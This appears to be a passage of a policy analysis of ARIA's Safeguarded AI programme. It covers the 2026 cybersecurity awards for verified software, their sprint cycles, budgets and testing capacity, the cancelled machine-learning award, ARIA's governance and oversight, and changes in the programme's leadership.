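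Teams own the software they build but have to publish their specifications and proofs. This may reveal more than some companies expect. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, programmers write much of the proof inside the program, so it would be difficult to publish the proof without the code. If a team has taken no steps to sell or deploy its software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the code.

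### Eight projects

In October 2026, ARIA announced £22 million for eight projects, two more than the most it had planned. According to ARIA's *Insights*, the projects will test whether AI can help to prove things about "production-grade software and hardware". Their subjects include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA does not name the teams or the testing partner on its programme page.

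The average is £2.75 million per project, near the bottom of the advertised range. If the £22 million also pays for a separate testing team, it covers exactly eight builders at £2.5 million each and one tester at £2 million, the lowest figures in the call. ARIA may instead have counted the testing team as one of the eight projects, or paid it from another part of the budget.

If the teams started on time, they finished their first cycle on 26 October, a few days before the announcement. The programme page gives no results from that cycle. ARIA wanted the testers' reports to serve as a credible outside record of how well each system withstood attack. Even a few published reports would be the best early evidence of whether the method works.

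ARIA kept the call open for more building teams. It had planned to review late proposals about once a month but switched to quarterly batches. Innovate UK Business Connect gives 31 October as the first cut-off and 30 November as the date for replies. A team that just missed the cut-off could wait about three months for the next one, longer than an eight-week cycle.

Late starters also get fewer cycles. If the next cut-off is the end of January 2027, and ARIA again takes a month to decide and four weeks to sign, new teams will start in late March. They will have about eight months, which is enough for four cycles but less than the ten months of the shortest project in the original call. ARIA has kept the right to make no awards in a round or to close the call early, and by spring it may be better to spend any remaining money extending the best existing projects.

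### Computing and testing

The period from 1 September 2026 to 30 November 2027 lasts 65 weeks, enough for eight cycles with a week to spare. But ARIA planned a break for a workshop after the third cycle and a showcase at the end, so some teams may complete only seven.

ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over eight cycles that is up to £1.6 million, or 58% of an average award. The other £1.15 million would pay for four people for 15 months at the £200,000 a year each assumed earlier, with £150,000 left over. Across all eight projects, computing could cost £12.8 million, more than half of ARIA's cybersecurity money. ARIA had cancelled an £18 million plan to develop its own AI, and spending this much on running other developers' models is consistent with Dalrymple's bet on commercial ones.

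Testing is harder to fit in. The call mentions up to six building teams and elsewhere says that the testers would handle three to five at once. If each of the eight projects is a building team on the same calendar, the testers have to attack eight systems in one week.

Suppose the testers receive £2.5 million and spend half of it on computing. The rest would pay for five people. During the six weeks of building, they could spend a little under four person-weeks preparing for each of the eight systems. In the testing week, each system would get about three person-days. With five systems, each would get six person-weeks of preparation and five person-days of testing.

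For comparison, the HACMS hackers had six weeks to attack a drone. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, says the security firm Trail of Bits spent six months, more than three of ARIA's cycles, preparing to review one system, the Miden virtual machine. The firm's AI agents built analysis tools and a model of the machine in Lean. With their help, the firm found a missing check that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money from account holders. Most of ARIA's targets should need less preparation, because Miden had its own programming language and almost no existing tools.

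Finding no flaws in such a short test would be weak evidence that the software has none. Suppose the testers have a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw in any one cycle. The chance that they miss it is 70% after one cycle and 24% after four cycles of attacking the same software, if the attempts are independent. Teams that keep extending the same software will therefore end up with better-tested results than teams that move to something new each time.

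ARIA could also use the testers better by starting the teams a week apart. With eight teams on an eight-week cycle, one system would be ready for testing each week, and all five testers could work on it together. Their total testing time would stay the same, but every system would be tested by whoever in the group knew most about that kind of software. ARIA would also no longer have to discuss eight reports and approve eight new targets in the same week.

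### Comparison with the machine-learning competition

The cybersecurity competition was much quicker and simpler than the one for the machine-learning organisation a year earlier:

| | Machine learning, 2025 | Cybersecurity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write a proposal | 14 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Call to planned decision | About 21 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Call to planned start | About 27 weeks | About 15 weeks |
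| Longest proposal | 50 pages | 5 pages |
| Outside money required | £3.6 million | None |
| Commitment | £18 million to one new organisation for two years | £22 million to eight projects for up to 15 months |
| Work agreed in advance | Four objectives | The first target |

The sprints account for little of the difference in speed. Machine-learning applicants, unlike the cybersecurity teams, had to plan a new institution and find donors. ARIA had been almost as fast with the software and interface teams in 2025, when it planned to decide in 12 weeks and start work in about 16. The 2026 method is new in that ARIA can change the work after making the award.

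Funding in eight-week sprints makes a badly chosen target much cheaper. An average project costs about £340,000 per cycle, so ARIA would lose roughly that much before it could replace the target. By contrast, the machine-learning organisation would have received £18 million for objectives that ARIA had fixed before the organisation opened.

ARIA could abandon the machine-learning competition quickly because it had not yet chosen a recipient (ARIA, 2025). Six months after an award, it would have faced an organisation with staff, a secure building and one main funder. A cybersecurity team of two to four people is easier to redirect, and if one project fails, the other seven can continue. However, ARIA describes the meeting at the end of each cycle as a chance to choose a better target, not as a decision about whether to continue funding. A disappointing team may therefore keep receiving money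 for easier work unless ARIA is willing to end its grant.

Applicants also risk less under the new method. Two people working full time on a bid for all six weeks would cost about £46,000, less than half the estimate for a machine-learning bid, and most teams could probably write five pages in much less time.

To work at this speed, ARIA gave up the slower parts of the machine-learning plan, including an independent board and a secure laboratory, which could not be set up in six weeks.

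### Work that takes longer than six weeks

Short cycles suit software whose correct behaviour is already documented. SSH, for example, has published standards that a team can immediately start turning into a formal specification. Short cycles also suit teams that already work together and have their own tools, because a group that needs two months to hire an engineer would miss its first deadline.

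Work that depends on other people is harder to fit into a sprint. A team protecting a water company might need dozens of interviews, as HASH did in its pilot, before it knew what to prove. The company might then allow changes to its control system only during planned shutdowns. ARIA regards adoption as the programme's ultimate test and has offered introductions to operators, along with extra money for teams ready to deploy. But a team that has to deliver something verified every six weeks will be tempted to put off talking to operators.

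Basic research could suffer too. ARIA points out that many processors are specified only in prose documents, which run to hundreds of pages and are sometimes ambiguous. Someone has to turn such a document into precise mathematics before anyone can prove that a program is safe on that processor. After six weeks a team might have half of this mathematical description and nothing for the testers to attack, although the finished description could be useful to hundreds of later projects. The tooling area can fund some of this work, but its teams' remit has already widened.

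The cycle also sets aside no time for repairs. If the testers find a serious flaw in the seventh week, the builders have one week to learn from it and choose their next target. They must leave the flaw or fix it during the next six weeks, when they are supposed to be building something more ambitious. A team that wants to impress ARIA has an incentive to do the new work first.

Longer cycles would give teams slightly more time to build. With 16-week cycles and the same two weeks for testing and review, a team would have 56 of 64 weeks for building, compared with 48 under ARIA's plan. But it would choose a target only four times instead of eight, and by METR's trend, the length of tasks AI could handle would double between choices. I think ARIA's interval is about right for choosing targets, but ARIA should let teams spend some whole cycles on repairs and installation, and count that work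 as success.

If a team completes eight cycles without a break, the testers will deliver their last report around 15 November 2027, two weeks before the funding stops. The builders will have only those two weeks of paid time to fix any problems the testers find in the final versions, which will be the most ambitious and the most likely to go into use.

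## Who could change the plan and who checks the changes

Dalrymple could end an £18 million competition after one conversation and one call because Parliament had set ARIA up to make such decisions itself. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 allows the agency to give particular weight to research with large potential benefits, even if it carries a high risk of failure. The Act also bars ministers from dissolving ARIA for ten years, so they cannot close it over a few expensive failures before 2032.

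### What ministers control

ARIA's sponsor is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) lets ARIA choose its own programmes and leaves decisions about which projects to fund to people with relevant technical expertise. ARIA needed the Treasury to approve only one business case for its entire first multi-year budget. Public bodies normally need permission to spend money on anything "novel" or "contentious", but DSIT accepted that research of that kind is ARIA's job and does not need this permission.

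The Secretary of State appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive members of ARIA's board, can remove them, and can attach conditions to ARIA's grant. The Secretary of State can also give ARIA binding orders on national security grounds. That power could matter to a programme about dual-use AI, though nothing public suggests that a minister has used it on Safeguarded AI.

ARIA must send DSIT financial figures every month and publish an annual report with its accounts. The Secretary of State and a senior official each meet the chair at least twice a year. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, can summon the chief executive. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, audits the accounts. He can also investigate whether ARIA has used its money well, and can see documents held by the teams it funds.

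The National Audit Office's power to study value for money is best suited to a question like whether ARIA should have cancelled the machine-learning award. An ordinary audit tests whether the accounts are accurate and the spending was proper, so an unwise decision can pass it. The office does not seem to have published a value-for-money study of ARIA.

DSIT will not formally review ARIA until 2032, more than four years after Safeguarded AI ends, and it needs ARIA's consent to hold a review sooner. The framework agreement was due for an update by January 2026, but in June 2026 the government's web page for it, DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), still had the April 2023 version.

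### What outsiders can ask for

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask most public bodies for documents. DSIT is not exempt and can release whatever it holds about ARIA, but ARIA does not have to give DSIT a document just because someone has asked DSIT for it. If only ARIA held the analysis behind the cancellation, neither body would have to give it to an unsuccessful applicant who asked for it. ARIA does have to follow separate rules on environmental information, which might cover some papers from the energy pilots but probably nothing about the machine-learning award.

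Instead of answering requests for information, ARIA agreed to publish its larger operating costs, the regional spread of its grants, and the recipients of its programme funding, except those that are sensitive for national security. These lists show who received money but not why ARIA awarded it or stopped. They can also mislead, as when one quarterly list (ARIA, 2025) described the £1 million call for machine-learning planning teams as "Phase 2", although the sum and the three-and-a-half-month length are those of the first phase.

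### What a programme director can decide

According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the Board delegates authority to the chief executive, and it passes from there to the executive team and programme directors. ARIA accepts some risk of missing its budget because its model depends on directors being free to cut projects and move money at short notice. Its standard research agreement supports this by committing teams to work "at the direction of" ARIA's programmes.

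The main decisions in Safeguarded AI divide roughly like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| ARIA's overall budget | Ministers and Parliament |
| ARIA's annual plan and appetite for risk | The Board |
| Whether to approve a new programme | ARIA's executives |
| What the thesis and the calls ask for, and how funded teams should change course | The programme director, with advice |
| Which teams to fund | The director proposes and the chief executive approves |
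| Whether to cancel the machine-learning award | Dalrymple proposed it and Gur approved |

The last row is based on one case. ARIA's governance statement gives no sum above which a director must ask the chief executive, and Dalrymple may have called Gur out of prudence. He did not mention the Board. It held four regular meetings that year, so waiting for the next one could have taken about three months. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by nearly 80% in that time. Dalrymple told ARIA he was grateful that it lets directors change direction "before the picture is complete".

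ARIA is more concerned about directors intervening too little than too much. In 2025–26 it added "portfolio management too passive" to its three main strategic risks and introduced a yearly review of every programme to check that it is still working on the most pressing questions. ARIA's internal auditors gave its controls for monitoring programmes their top rating, but that rating only assesses procedures.

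A second new entry among the top three was "programme selection and challenge", which is closer to the concern that nobody tests a director's ideas hard enough. One of ARIA's remedies was to recruit a chief technology officer, Rowstron. He suggested stopping the competition, so the remedy worked in that case. But in March 2026 ARIA made him chief AI scientist, a job about using AI to speed up research. When the annual report came out in July, ARIA was still introducing the post of chief science and technology officer to oversee technical quality across its programmes.

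### Who leads the programme now?

ARIA usually appoints programme directors for three years and can extend the term by two (*Term-limited by design*, 2026). Dalrymple had served almost three years when he handed over to Ammann in early 2026. ARIA presented the handover as normal, since it wants programmes to continue after their founders leave. It argues that a director with a deadline is more willing to cut projects that are not working. The drawback is that a director who makes a promise may leave before anyone can check it, and Safeguarded AI was always likely to outlast Dalrymple's first term.

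Fisher succeeded Gur as chief executive on 2 February 2026. She led HACMS, the main precedent for ARIA's funding of verified software. That makes her unusually well qualified to judge the cybersecurity work, but she may be less inclined to ask whether ARIA should fund verified software at all. Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall in November 2025, after ARIA had named Fisher but before she started, and there is no evidence that she asked for the change.

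It is unclear who directs the programme now. On 23 November 2026, ARIA's programme page listed a team of four but no programme director. The four were Dalrymple as technical adviser, two people in support roles, and Agustín Martínez Suñé, a specialist in formal verification and machine learning, in Ammann's former job as science and technology lead. The same page still carried the notice of Ammann's appointment. ARIA does not seem to have announced that she has left or been replaced, and the list may be incomplete.

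The gap in the staff list matters because the cybersecurity call is still open, and under ARIA's procedure a programme director proposes which teams to fund. ARIA also has to approve a new target for each team every eight weeks. Somebody is presumably doing this work, but applicants and taxpayers cannot tell who is responsible.

Bengio's position is also unclear. As scientific director, he was to concentrate on two areas. ARIA has since cancelled the main award in one and the second phase of the other. He was not on the November team list, but ARIA does not seem to have announced that his role has ended. Dalrymple did not mention Bengio when describing how the machine-learning award ended, although he may have consulted him separately.

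In August 2026 ARIA also reorganised its opportunity spaces and placed Safeguarded AI in Trust Everything, Everywhere, along with Collective Flourishing, a former space on collective decision-making. Trust Everything, Everywhere came from another director, Alex Obadia, who wants to extend tools like encryption to dealings in the physical world. His programme, Scaling Trust, is meant to let AI agents negotiate securely and check each other's claims. Safeguarded AI fits the space reasonably well, since its tools are also supposed to let people rely on work by AI agents they do not trust. The move does not show that Obadia has taken over Safeguarded AI.

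At about the same time, Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair from the beginning, resigned. He left on 7 September 2026, days after joining Anthropic to manage its international affairs. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had called holding both roles a "clear conflict of interest" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). She also asked the government how it had assessed the conflict. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford described the decision as his own.

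The conflict was relevant to Safeguarded AI because the programme now relies on commercial models, and its cybersecurity teams could spend millions of pounds running them. Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, so he was still chair when ARIA announced the eight cybersecurity awards on 29 October. There is no sign that he influenced them, and the chief executive, not the chair, approves such awards. The decision to rely on commercial models came almost a year before he took the job.

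By December 2026, none of the four people Dalrymple named in his account of the cancellation was known to still hold the same post. Dalrymple had become an adviser to the programme and Gur an adviser to ARIA. Rowstron had changed jobs, and Ammann had been promoted and later no longer appeared on the team list. Anyone assessing their decisions has to rely mainly on ARIA's written records.

### What ARIA published, and when

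| Change | Approximate date | What ARIA published |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning award cancelled | Autumn 2025 | Interview with Dalrymple, 28 November 2025 |
| Second phase of applications cancelled | Early 2026 | Undated notice with reasons |
| Ammann succeeded Dalrymple | By April 2026 | Notice, article and filmed interview |
| New aims for the whole programme | November 2025 to May 2026 | New thesis, May 2026 |
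| New opportunity space | August 2026 | Note from Fisher on the wider reorganisation, 3 August 2026 |
| No director on the team list | By 23 November 2026 | Apparently nothing |

Parts of the change are well documented. Dalrymple gave his reasons himself about eight weeks after the application deadline, and admitted that stopping had not been his idea. ARIA also kept the original thesis and the old calls online, so anyone can compare the first plan with the current one. But ARIA did not publish a full statement of the new aims until May 2026, the same month it asked teams to apply for cybersecurity funding.

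The annual report to Parliament covers the change in part of one sentence, where ARIA wrote that it had pivoted "elements" of Safeguarded AI to strengthen the technical foundations and tooling. The report does not mention that ARIA had called off the programme's largest planned award.

ARIA's funding page records the cancellation, but it describes the first phase as funding "up to 5 teams" without naming them or assessing their plans. The two planning teams in ARIA's spending data received about £100,000 each, far less than an equal share of the £1 million on offer, to work out how a secure, non-profit AI laboratory should govern itself. Leaving out their plans is a waste, because other people may want to build such a laboratory. In the explanatory notes to the ARIA bill, which UK Parliament published in 2021, the government expected even failures to have value, for example when scientists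 pursuing one goal discover something else useful. ARIA could publish the plans if the teams agreed.

ARIA does not seem to have published the results of the software and interface teams' 12-month reviews, due around June 2026, or explained why its list of funded projects marks some theory projects as closed.

Success is also hard to define. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* of May 2026, Ammann wrote that if the programme succeeds, "societal resilience takes a step-change forward". Her figure of hundreds of millions of pounds a year is an estimate of what the technology could be worth, not a target with a deadline. Dalrymple's 2024 test was also loose, but it required a controller to beat existing practice.

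If the programme ended in 2027 with a verified firewall at ten water companies but no controller for anything physical, it would be a clear success by the 2026 thesis and close to a failure by the 2024 thesis. A target such as "five operators use software that the testers failed to break in two successive cycles" would have been easy to write in May 2026 and to check at the end.

### How much freedom should directors have?

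In the annual report, Clifford argued that directors need wide discretion to stop projects and redirect funding when things don't work out. He called this the essence of good stewardship when both risk and reward are high. Fisher, drawing on her time at DARPA, argues that a fixed term forces a director to be decisive. The government had earlier promised programme managers "significant autonomy", according to the House of Lords Library's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill*. In *Stay bold, ARIA*, Gur told his colleagues to stay ambitious even at the risk of failure.

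The budget figures suggest that ARIA is willing to stop weak projects. In 2025–26 it was allowed to spend £183.9 million and spent £152.3 million, and it says it does not try to spend up to its limit. A funder under pressure to use its whole budget by the end of March has a reason to keep funding weak projects. Letting directors stop projects at their own discretion also reduces the pull of sunk costs. A director who needs a committee's permission has to persuade the people who approved a project that they were wrong, and may find it easier to let it run.

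The case for more scrutiny starts with the programme's £59 million of public money. Each change to Safeguarded AI had a reasonable explanation, but together they replaced most of the original tests before anyone could apply them. A director with this much freedom can always move to a more promising aim, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the move reflects good judgement or avoids a bad result. No prominent critic seems to have made this argument about Safeguarded AI. Onwurah asked about Clifford's conflict of interest, not the programme.

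The nearest thing to an official view concerns a different funder, UK Research and Innovation. The National Audit Office's *Well managed risk taking key to boosting pioneering research and innovation* urged it to take bolder decisions and to define more clearly what its main priorities should achieve. The two recommendations go together because it is safer to let people change their methods quickly if everyone knows what result they are supposed to produce.

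ARIA could provide more scrutiny without slowing its directors down, because most of the missing scrutiny could come after a decision. Within a month of any large change, it could publish the date, who agreed to it, the evidence on each objective, where the money went, and what would show that the change was a mistake. For the machine-learning award, Dalrymple might have spent an afternoon writing that he would be wrong about world-modelling if, by June 2027, commercial AI still could not draft a model of part of the grid that engineers were willing to use.
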